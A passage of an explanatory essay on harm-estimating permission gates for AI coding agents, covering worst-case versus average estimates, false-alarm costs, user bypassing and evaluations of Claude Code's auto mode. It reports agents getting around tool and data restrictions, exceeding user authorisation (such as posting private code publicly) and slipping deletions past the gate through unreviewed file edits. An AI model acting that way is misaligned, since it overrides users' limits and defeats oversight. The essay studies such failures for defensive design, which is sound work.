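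There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee again requires α to be below 0.00005. At values that low, the gate blocked almost everything. The theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001, and the settings that performed well were in that range.

The team also checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true probability. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion, gates with a large α usually gave too low an estimate. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous levers, where an underestimate matters less.

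The test conditions were close to ideal for the posterior average because the hidden list in each episode came from the same distribution that the gate used as its prior. The average was therefore calibrated over many episodes. The experiment shows the downside of pessimism when the models are right, but not whether pessimism helps when they are wrong.

### If the true theory has no weight

The guarantee disappears if the true theory has a prior weight of zero. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin, and their example can be adapted to harm. Suppose a cleanup does harm half the time, but the gate has only two theories, with harm rates of 10% and 90%. Each harmless cleanup multiplies the odds for the 10% theory by nine, and each harmful one divides them by nine. The posterior therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

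With α at 0.01, the gate drops the 90% theory as soon as harmless cleanups outnumber harmful ones by three. Its worst-case estimate of harm is then 10%, although the true rate is 50%. With α at 0.00005, it takes a lead of five. A random sequence of outcomes eventually produces a lead of any size, so no positive α prevents this error.

One possible remedy is to use partial theories. Nobody can write down a complete theory of a company's servers, let alone give it a sensible prior weight, but an engineer can briefly describe what might go wrong, such as a nightly job copying deletions to the backup. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only such partial explanations, but they leave these to future work. They also note that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and that an agent may learn to exploit errors in the network that estimates the bound.

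### Caution outside the predictor

Later designs from Bengio's group use an average over theories instead of the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. One proposed use is as a gate for agents that do have goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging over theories is already a safeguard. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training may produce a predictor that relies entirely on one of them, possibly the one under which the action is harmless. For the branches, the most probable theory gives an estimate of 0.1%, while the average is 23 times as high.

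They also give a reason to be wary of deliberately biased predictors. They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. They argue that a classifier trained only to fit its observations has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. By this reasoning, training a predictor to overestimate harm would give it a small preference of the kind that Scientist AI is supposed to lack. Putting a margin in the threshold instead would avoid this because it doesn't change the predictor.

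*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which the research organisation LawZero published in July 2026, develops this into a formal design. The training objective's only optimum is the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, models and data, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

They also define what they call epistemic caution, which isn't pessimism. For a level ρ, the predictor fails if it

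- gives an estimate below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or
- gives an estimate above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

With ρ at 2%, the predictor fails if it reports less than 1% when the posterior is above 2%, or more than 99% when the posterior is below 98%. It is epistemically cautious if, at every level ρ, such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

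Moderate pessimism passes this test. A predictor that multiplies every estimate by five reports 10% when the posterior is 2%, which isn't close enough to either extreme to fail. But it does fail when the posterior is 20%, because it reports nearly 100%. The worst-case estimate for the branches also fails, for example at a ρ of 25%, because it is 90% when the posterior average is 2.3%. By this definition, a gate that reports its worst-case estimate as a probability is overconfident.

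The definition compares the predictor with the posterior, not with the world, so a predictor can satisfy it even when the posterior greatly underestimates harm. It also allows rare failures, and an agent that searches for plans with low harm estimates may find the plans where the predictor fails. The Scientist AI proposal therefore requires the gate to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The LawZero paper's guarantees do not cover deliberately misleading queries.

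### Margins, and the comparison with doing nothing

In the LawZero design, the threshold's margin depends on the predictor's error. If the predictor's estimate is very probably within one percentage point of the posterior, a gate that should block everything with a posterior above 3% can block everything with an estimate above 2%. It would then block the branch deletion, which is estimated at 2.3%. More computing power might shrink the error to half a point, which would raise the cut-off to 2.5%, and the gate would allow the deletion.

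This margin covers only errors in calculating the posterior. A shortage of evidence is supposed to show up in the posterior itself, as weight on the more alarming theories. The posterior should also reflect any vagueness in the instructions. If "clean up old branches" might refer to the shared server or only to the user's own machine, both readings should contribute to the estimate.

The gate applies its threshold to the increase in the odds of harm over withholding the output, which it measures as a difference in log-odds:

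ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the output and p₀ is the probability without it. A negative difference counts as zero. The paper's rule governs the release of predictions, but it can also govern actions if the agent has a safe default. The table shows three invented cases.

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Increase in percentage points | Difference in log-odds |
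|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.69 blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of harm, so it blocks the first two cases and allows the last. This is odd if the gate is judged by average loss, because going from 50% to 52% adds as much expected harm as going from 1% to 3%, and a thousand times as much as going from 0.001% to 0.003%. A log-odds threshold is stricter about rare harms than about harms that are already likely. Bengio and colleagues also set a floor on the probabilities to avoid infinite values, so the gate does not detect any increase that stays below the floor. A team worried about one-in-a-million disasters would have to set the floor below one in a million.

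The comparison helps when stopping is also risky. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database. If stopping has a 10% chance of losing data and continuing has a 4% chance, the difference is negative, so the gate allows the next step. But the rule doesn't determine what the agent should do if both options are unacceptable.

Small increases can also add up. If 100 steps each raise the log-odds by 0.05, no single step comes near the threshold, but together they could multiply the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit for the whole run. They suggest dividing this limit among the steps as a risk budget, but they don't prove that the per-step limits are enough to keep a run within that budget.

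The main safety theorem in the LawZero paper addresses a different danger, a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It bounds the chance that training produces such a predictor by the product of how common such predictors are among those that fit the data about equally well and how much training favours them. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would usually take many coordinated underestimates and nothing in training rewards them. In their example, a chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the gate made the same kind of mistake 100 times for each user, or 10,000 times in all.

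The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. Most of the accidents that a coding agent's gate has to prevent are of this kind. For example, a single mistake can delete a colleague's only copy of a file. To prevent such accidents, the design relies on the accuracy of the posterior and the size of the margin.

### What each estimate has to get right

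The worst-case gate requires a harm estimate at least as high as the true value, while the LawZero gate requires one that matches the posterior, so the two estimates go wrong in different ways.

With a 3% threshold, a gate that uses the posterior average allows the branch deletion because the nightly-builds theory has a weight of 2%. If the weight were 2.8%, the gate would block the deletion. Few people could defend 2% over 2.8% for a theory about somebody else's working habits, so the decision is fragile. But the stakes in such a close case are modest if the threshold is right. If the weights are accurate, about 23 in 1,000 such deletions will do harm, a rate the team accepted when it chose the threshold.

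The worst-case gate with α at 0.01 gives the same estimate whether the nightly-builds theory has a weight of 2% or 20%, so it doesn't need accurate weights in that range. But its estimate drops from 90% to 5% when the weight falls from just above 1% to just below. With a threshold of 10%, that tiny change would turn a block into permission, while the average would hardly change.

The worst-case rule thus suits a team that can list the serious possibilities but can't weigh them, if it sets α low enough to keep them all and has a safe way to test the alarming ones. If the team's weights are roughly right, the average is a better fit. The case for either rule is mostly theoretical so far. The exploding bandit is a small simulation with a correct prior, and the LawZero paper leaves tests of epistemic caution to future work.

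Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to bring the two designs closer. A separate model could estimate how wrong the predictor is likely to be about a particular action, and the gate could lower its threshold as that estimated error grows. The gate would then apply a stricter test to an unfamiliar cleanup than to a routine one, as it does under an upper bound, but a person asked to approve the unfamiliar cleanup would still see the predictor's best estimate.

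## What do people and agents do when the gate blocks too much?

Every comparison so far has assumed that the gate stays on. But people can switch a gate off, exempt some actions from it, or approve its prompts without reading them. Any of these is a bypass, and a bypassed gate stops nothing. If harmful actions are as common in bypassed work as in the rest, then

harm stopped = catch rate × share of work still under the gate

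The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate blocks when it is on, or one minus the miss rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict gate catches 95% of harmful actions but annoys users enough that they bypass it in 40% of sessions. It then stops 95% × 60%, or 57%, of the harm. If a looser gate catches only 83% but users bypass it in just 5% of sessions, it stops 79%. The strict gate stops less harm than the looser one once users bypass the strict gate in more than 17% of sessions.

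How much harm the gate stops depends on which sessions people run without it. If they switch the strict gate off mainly on throwaway test machines, the 40% of sessions without it might contain only 10% of the harm, and the gate would still stop 85.5% of the total. If they switch it off during urgent repairs to a live server, those sessions might contain 70% of the harm, and the gate would stop 28.5%. Using an upper bound on the probability of harm could encourage the second pattern, because people trying unfamiliar tools would have the most reason to turn the gate off.

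The formula counts only harm, but false blocks cause losses too. In the invented record of 10,000 actions, with a loss of 60 for each harm and 1 for each false block, the total loss without a gate is 12,000. A gate with a 5% threshold prevents 7,540 of this and one with a 1% threshold prevents 7,760, so the stricter gate is better by about 3%. If nobody bypasses the looser gate, the stricter one loses this advantage once it is bypassed in 3% of sessions. A strict gate can be bypassed more often when harms are more serious. With a loss of 999 for each harm, it stays ahead until it is bypassed in 12% of sessions.

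### The price of crying wolf

Weather forecasters have the same problem, since a warning is useless if people ignore it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put dollar values on the losses in Aesop's fable. Responding to a cry costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf costs $600, because it kills three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his cries could then be false alarms. But the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, so the 10% threshold, which assumes that villagers always respond, was wrong for them.

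Roulston and Smith model this by letting the share of people who respond depend on the warning threshold t:

share who respond = t^λ

Here λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always responds. When λ is 0.2, 40% of people respond if the warning threshold is 1%, and 79% respond if it is 30%. Suppose that taking precautions costs 1% of what the disaster would, and that forecast probabilities are spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. The best threshold would be 1% if everyone complied, but it is about 30% when λ is 0.2, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half.

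The UK Met Office used a 60% probability threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high for disasters that cost so much more than the precautions. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance may justify it. But if people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, adjusting the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because such people respond only when disaster is almost certain.

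The same reasoning applies to a gate, because a user who bypasses it avoids the false blocks but loses the protection. The table shows how much each threshold saves on the invented record if the share of work under the gate follows this formula. Each harm again counts as a loss of 60.

| Threshold | Nobody bypasses | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,950 | 2,140 | 590 |
| 5% | 7,540 | 4,140 | 380 |
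| 1% | 7,760 | 3,090 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 2,200 | 550 | 2 |

The best threshold in the table rises from 1% to 5% with mildly intolerant users, and to 20% with very intolerant ones. With very intolerant users, even the best threshold saves less than a tenth of what the gate would save if nobody bypassed it, and no other threshold can make up the difference.

The formula for λ is only a convenient assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. Their advice about estimates doesn't depend on the formula. Someone who issues a plain warning has to guess how people will react and set the threshold accordingly, but a forecaster who issues probabilities should report the best estimate undistorted. Similarly, a gate's threshold should account for bypassing as well as the stakes. Accounting for bypassing makes the gate looser, which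 is the opposite of what pessimism does.

### Programmers who approve everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how people treat an agent's gate. The company's coding agent used to ask users for permission before running any command they had not already allowed with a rule. Users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

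By June 2026, about half of the tool's command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed every command that starts a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python script that deletes files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

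An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people stopped reading. If only 2% of the commands were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of them. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests they pay attention to some questions. But people may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, which has little to do with harm.

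An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

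Fatigue would produce this drop, but even early in a session about 83% of testers approved the command. If fatigue explains the whole decline, a gate that prompted users much less often might raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%. Something other than fatigue must explain the remaining approvals. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

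If these testers behaved like real users and harm were equally common in every session, prompts would catch 13.6% of the harm in the three-quarters of sessions that began with prompts switched on, or about 10% of all harm.

The company published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic gate, so it had a reason to stress how badly the prompts worked. Asking about nearly everything is also different from using a pessimistic estimate. A prompt looks much the same for a routine test and for a branch deletion, so it doesn't alert the user to the riskier command. A pessimistic gate that stopped one action in 50, and stopped the riskier ones, might annoy people far less. The figures show how people behave when interruptions are constant, but choosing a threshold depends on how quickly bypassing grows as false blocks become more common, which the figures don't show.

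### False alarms in other fields

Research on disasters covers a wider range of false-alarm rates. In the United States between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, even after allowing for other differences. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more deaths. Residents' impressions of how often local warnings are false have little to do with the actual rate in their county, but the actual rate does predict how they respond. To find out whether its gate blocks too much, a team should therefore look at how often people switch it off rather than rely on a survey.

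Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, where doctors override between about half and nearly all drug-safety alerts, though many of those overrides are medically sound. Researchers in workplace security use the term "compliance budget" for the limited effort and delay that employees will accept for the sake of security. Once employees have used up this budget, they start to skip security steps, so a needless block can lead someone to ignore a justified one later.

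Other evidence is more reassuring. Most people who evacuate for a hurricane that misses them evacuate again the next time. A false alarm about a dam failure in California frustrated residents but didn't make them less willing to respond. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) explains part of the difference. A single false alarm usually does no lasting damage if people understand why it happened, but warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. Unlike a hurricane warning, a gate can block the same person several times a day, and it often gives only a brief reason.

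*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment closest to the dispute over harm estimates. Students played a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid advised some players to salt at a lower probability than this, and others only at a higher one. Some players also saw the probability of frost.

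An aid that advises salting when the probability of frost is at least 10% behaves just like one that doubles every probability and then applies the correct 20% threshold. The table shows the results over 60 nights. The average nightly costs are calculated from the probability of frost so that lucky guesses don't affect them.

| Aid advises salting from | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Cost if players always obeyed | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and probability |
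|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Players with no advice at all also had an average cost of $1,084. The pessimistic aid therefore gave players no benefit on average, although anyone who had obeyed it every night would have done much better. Players followed the aid with the 40% threshold less than the two middle aids, but they made up for its missing warnings by salting on some nights when it advised against it. Making up for a missing warning is harder once an agent has deleted a file.

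The difference between the 20% and 30% thresholds could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little support for loosening a threshold slightly to win people over. Showing players the probability helped more. With the aid set at 20%, it reduced the average cost from $1,050 to $991 and made players more likely to follow the advice. In an earlier version of the game, players followed the advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it, and explaining how the aid calculated its threshold made no measurable difference.

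This favours a gate that shows an accurate estimate next to its decision. An inflated estimate would lose that benefit once users noticed that deletions rated at a 10% risk almost never went wrong.

But calibrated probabilities can also make people too bold. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, and salting was only just worthwhile, players who saw the probability without any advice salted less often than players who saw only the forecast temperature, apparently because a one-in-five chance felt too small to act on. A gate usually deals with much smaller probabilities, and a user who sees "2%" may conclude that a deletion is safe even if losing the work would be 60 times as bad as the delay. The gate should therefore show its recommendation and the stakes along with the probability.

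### How often do gates interrupt harmless work?

People run into more false blocks when an agent takes more actions, so a false-block rate that sounds low for a single action can mean an interruption in almost every session. The table assumes sessions of 100 harmless actions and independent errors.

| False-block rate per action | Sessions with at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
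| 1% | 63% |
| 8.8% | over 99.9% |

The last row is the rate in the invented record with a 5% threshold. The three AgentDojo gates described earlier did worse, blocking at least 37% of benign cases. No user would leave a gate on for ordinary work if it blocked that often. But these test suites contain many harmless cases designed to look suspicious, while ordinary work is mostly file reads and test runs, so the same gate should block fewer harmless actions in daily use.

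At Gusto, a company that runs Claude Code with the automatic gate, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, according to Anthropic. If each session had 100 actions and blocks were independent, that would be about one block per 1,000 actions. But blocks probably cluster, since an agent that fails once often tries something similar, so the true rate per action could be several times higher. The 10% figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false ones, so it can't support the claim Anthropic bases on it, that the gate is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. It does suggest that a gate can be on all day without constantly interrupting people. Gusto had adopted the gate because the old prompts were driving its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

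The number of blocks also doesn't show how the agent responds to them. A false block barely affects the user if the agent finds a safe alternative within seconds, but the user loses the whole task if the agent gives up. Comparing the share of tasks completed with and without a gate reveals this difference. In the earlier AgentDojo tests, for example, one agent finished almost no tasks under a 5% limit on harmful episodes.

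Claude Code's automatic gate is meant to spare users from approving each action, but it switches back to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the gate became much more pessimistic, more sessions would return to these prompts, which caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment.

### Agents that meet an obstacle

People switch gates off because they lose patience. An agent may look for another way to finish its task because it was trained to finish tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several cases in which Claude models got around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Some involved real websites run by American government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and regards them as much less severe than the security incidents it had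 reported earlier. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases show that a restriction doesn't always stop a capable agent, but they don't compare stricter restrictions with looser ones, so we can't tell from them whether stricter restrictions cause more workarounds.

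*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed what the user has authorised. Four models attempted 286 tasks in several set-ups, for 6,864 runs in all. In one task, the user asks only for help with a programming error, and the agent posts some of the user's private code on a public forum. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across set-ups.

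This doesn't show that blocking causes workarounds either, because nothing in the experiment blocked the agents. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised action possible and made sure there was always a permitted way to finish the task. The agents still overstepped in about a fifth of runs. One of the pressures in the study resembles an irritating gate, since the permitted route takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. But the main comparison groups it with other ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under these pressures, against 17.6% when somebody had planted malicious instructions in otherwise matching tasks. Ordinary pressures may therefore matter at least as much as an attack, but how much of their effect comes from obstacles is unknown.

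A third piece of evidence is a single case inside Anthropic. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic gate stopped it. The upload failed because of a technical fault, not a gate, but a false block could have led the agent to try the same workaround.

Whether this matters for the threshold depends on what the agent does instead. In the invented record, tightening the threshold from 5% to 1% blocks another 1,000 actions, each with a 2% chance of harm. If the agent replaces each with another action that passes the gate, the stricter threshold reduces harm only if the replacements do harm less than 2% of the time. If they do harm 3% of the time, the number of harms rises from 20 to 30. The replacements could well be safer on average, since many agents respond to a block by making a backup or asking the user.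 A team could find out by running the same tasks under several thresholds and counting both the harm each block prevents and the harm the agent does afterward.

Asking the user looks promising. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after allowing for the model, the software around it and the kind of task. However, agents with better judgement may both ask more and overstep less, in which case forcing the others to ask would achieve little. The simulated user also answered every question immediately and refused every unauthorised action, whereas a real user might answer like the paid testers after 50 questions. Each block that leads to a question uses up some of the user's patience, so an agent under a pessimistic gate might find it harder to get a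 careful answer when it needs one.

### If bypassing is forbidden

An organisation can reply that it needn't loosen the gate, because it can forbid people to bypass it. Anthropic has already closed some of the easier ways around its own gate, which ignores users' broadest exemptions, such as the rule that allows every Python command. Administrators can also set the default mode for a whole organisation. The gate should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks.

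If the ban on bypassing the gate works, every action goes through the gate and the ordinary threshold formula applies again. But each false block then causes a larger loss, because the user can no longer override it, and this strengthens the case for a looser gate. Suppose that in the invented record the loss from a false block triples from 1 to 3, while the loss from each harm stays at 60. The formula's threshold rises from 1.6% to 3/63, or 4.8%. The total loss is now 7,920 at a threshold of 1% and 6,180 at 5%, so 5% is the better choice, whereas 1% was better before the ban.

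The ban may also fail in ways that the gate's records don't show, because users who can't get a command approved can run it themselves. Anthropic says that for actions its gate never approves, users have to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. A person who types the command may think harder about it than one who clicks "approve", but may also just copy what the agent proposed. A gate with a 1% threshold blocks 160 of the 200 harmful actions in the invented record. If users run a quarter of the blocked actions by hand without further thought, 40 of the blocked harms happen anyway. The total is then 80, though the log shows only the 40 that the gate missed. A 5% gate whose decisions people accept would do better, with 60 harms.

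Other users may move their work to an agent with no gate, perhaps on a personal account that the organisation can't see. Or the organisation may let people appeal a block to a colleague. If that colleague gets hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, they are likely to review them as carelessly as users answered the prompts. Appeals also delay the work for whoever needs it.

Forbidding bypass makes most sense where the harm is enormous and the gate can recognise it with few mistakes. A rule that no agent may delete the production database interrupts almost nobody, so people have little reason to resent it or work around it. A ban on overriding a gate that stops 2,000 of every 10,000 actions, including 1,840 harmless ones, would disrupt everybody's work every day.

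## How do gates in use combine caution with accuracy?

A gate for everyday work has to stop more than the few actions an organisation can ban outright, without interrupting harmless work too often. The best-documented attempt is auto mode, the automatic gate in Anthropic's Claude Code. Much of its caution is in how it selects actions for closer review.

### A cautious first look

According to Anthropic's engineering post, tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can usually review and reverse them later. Nearly everything else, including any shell command that the user hasn't approved in advance with a narrow rule, goes to a separate language model for review.

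The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to "err on the side of blocking" and answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Neither stage produces a probability, so we can't tell whether the first instruction raises the model's estimate of harm or lowers its threshold for blocking. Either change would have the same effect on a single yes-or-no answer.

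The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to allow a command it should block. It left out the output because attackers can plant instructions there. A version that saw both did worse in tests. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

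Anthropic tested the gate on its employees' ordinary actions, on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session of 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 42, and the two stages together about 2. Adding the second stage also means more misses, because it can only release actions that the first has flagged. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it and 11% of the overreaching ones.

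If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more harmful action. So it is worth having unless letting one harmful action through is worse than about 780 false blocks.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which the gate missed nine, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the gate tends to miss the same things as people, the true rate is higher.

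In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the history on the shared server. Multiplying the harm estimate would do little to prevent such errors, because the estimate is already near zero when a gate infers consent.

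Later figures look better. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of them. But those commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than a misread request.

### What a block costs

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than bypass the block. An agent blocked from deleting branches on the server, for example, could list them and ask which ones the user meant. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than a failed task.

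The threshold formula justifies a stricter gate when false blocks do less damage. If a harm is 60 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/61, or about 1.6%. If retries cut the loss from a false block to a tenth of its original size, the threshold falls to 0.1/60.1, or about 0.17%.

Retries also give a harmful plan more chances to get through. If the gate missed 17% of harmful proposals independently, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would 98% of the time. This is a reason for auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After that, it turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

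Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be chance. If a gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it would block three given harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. A run of three probably means that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous, or that the gate lacks some fact about the task and keeps making the same mistake, and the user can often tell which.

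These limits are practical only because of the second stage. With the first stage alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

### Actions that no estimate can approve

Some rules in auto mode apply however safe an action looks. Anthropic's configuration guide distinguishes soft blocks, which the user can lift, from hard blocks, which the user can't. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" lifts the soft block on overwriting shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The built-in hard block covers sending data to outsiders, and organisations can add others. Administrators can also set rules that block actions before the model sees them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that no permission rule can approve deleting a critical folder.

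The case for prohibiting some actions outright is that even a tiny chance of a very large loss can justify a block, and such small chances are hard to estimate. If leaking the company's passwords is a million times as bad as a false block, the gate should block any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of leaking them. Showing that the chance is that low takes about three million trials without a leak. An attacker can also phrase a request so that the estimate comes out low. A prohibition doesn't need an accurate estimate, but the gate must be able to recognise the forbidden action.

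A gate can also fail to recognize an action it is meant to catch. A rule that requires approval for commands starting with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. Rules that the model applies are written in ordinary language, so they cover more variants, but the model may still miss a disguised leak.

Auto mode is also pessimistic when it has no estimate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies the action if the server's review times out or returns an unreadable answer.

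### A test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch, and very similar items nearby were off limits. For example, a branch for the right ticket might belong to another user.

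| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Reviewed by the model | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Branch cleanup only | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% comes from file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it opened the project file that listed the stored items and removed the entry. The gate lets such edits through without review. Excluding them lowers the miss rate to 70%, so they account for only about 11 points of the 64-point gap.

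Most of the remaining difference between the two rates comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions arose by accident in ordinary work, and somebody had noticed that each went too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn that the two rates are not directly comparable. Telling the targets apart requires knowing who owns a branch or a job. That information often appears only in the output of earlier commands, which the reviewing model doesn't receive.

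The gate blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones. Overall, it was no better than chance at separating the two, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The gate became more cautious when requests concerned production systems instead of test systems. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%.

The test covered auto mode as it was in April 2026, using one agent model in artificial environments. When the gate blocked a safe command, the agent often tried it again, and each attempt counted as another false block. The 81% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary sessions, but it does show that the gate is weak on requests like "clean up old branches".

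### Better evidence instead of a stricter threshold

Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more facts. The model is now told which files have changed before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the gate before and after a round of such changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new gate caught about half of those the old gate had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old gate had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the false-block rate changed, so some of the gain may come from a stricter gate.

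*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of information more cleanly. Its gate, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace with no network access. A language model then reads a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read any passwords. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

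The study uses 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command, so a gate that judges only the wording must treat both alike. The table shows how one approving model performed with different evidence.

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
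| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing the whole conversation made the model more likely to block commands, whether harmful or harmless. Predicting the effects from the code reduced harm further, but the model still blocked most of the harmless commands paired with harmful ones. Observing the effects was the only method that reduced both the harmful commands allowed and the harmless commands blocked, and it added about half a second to each approved command.

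Evidence helps less when the model that reads it is weak. Showing a weaker approver the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A trial run also can't show everything. For a branch deletion on a shared server, Caper would record only an attempt to connect, because the isolated copy has no network, and the record would not show whether a colleague still needed the work.

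Caper's results also show that letting a blocked agent try again helps when the job can be done another way. The agent safely completed 17.6% of the dangerous tasks without a gate and 60.8% with Caper, often by switching to another method after a block. In one case it copied the files itself instead of running the tool that would have destroyed them.

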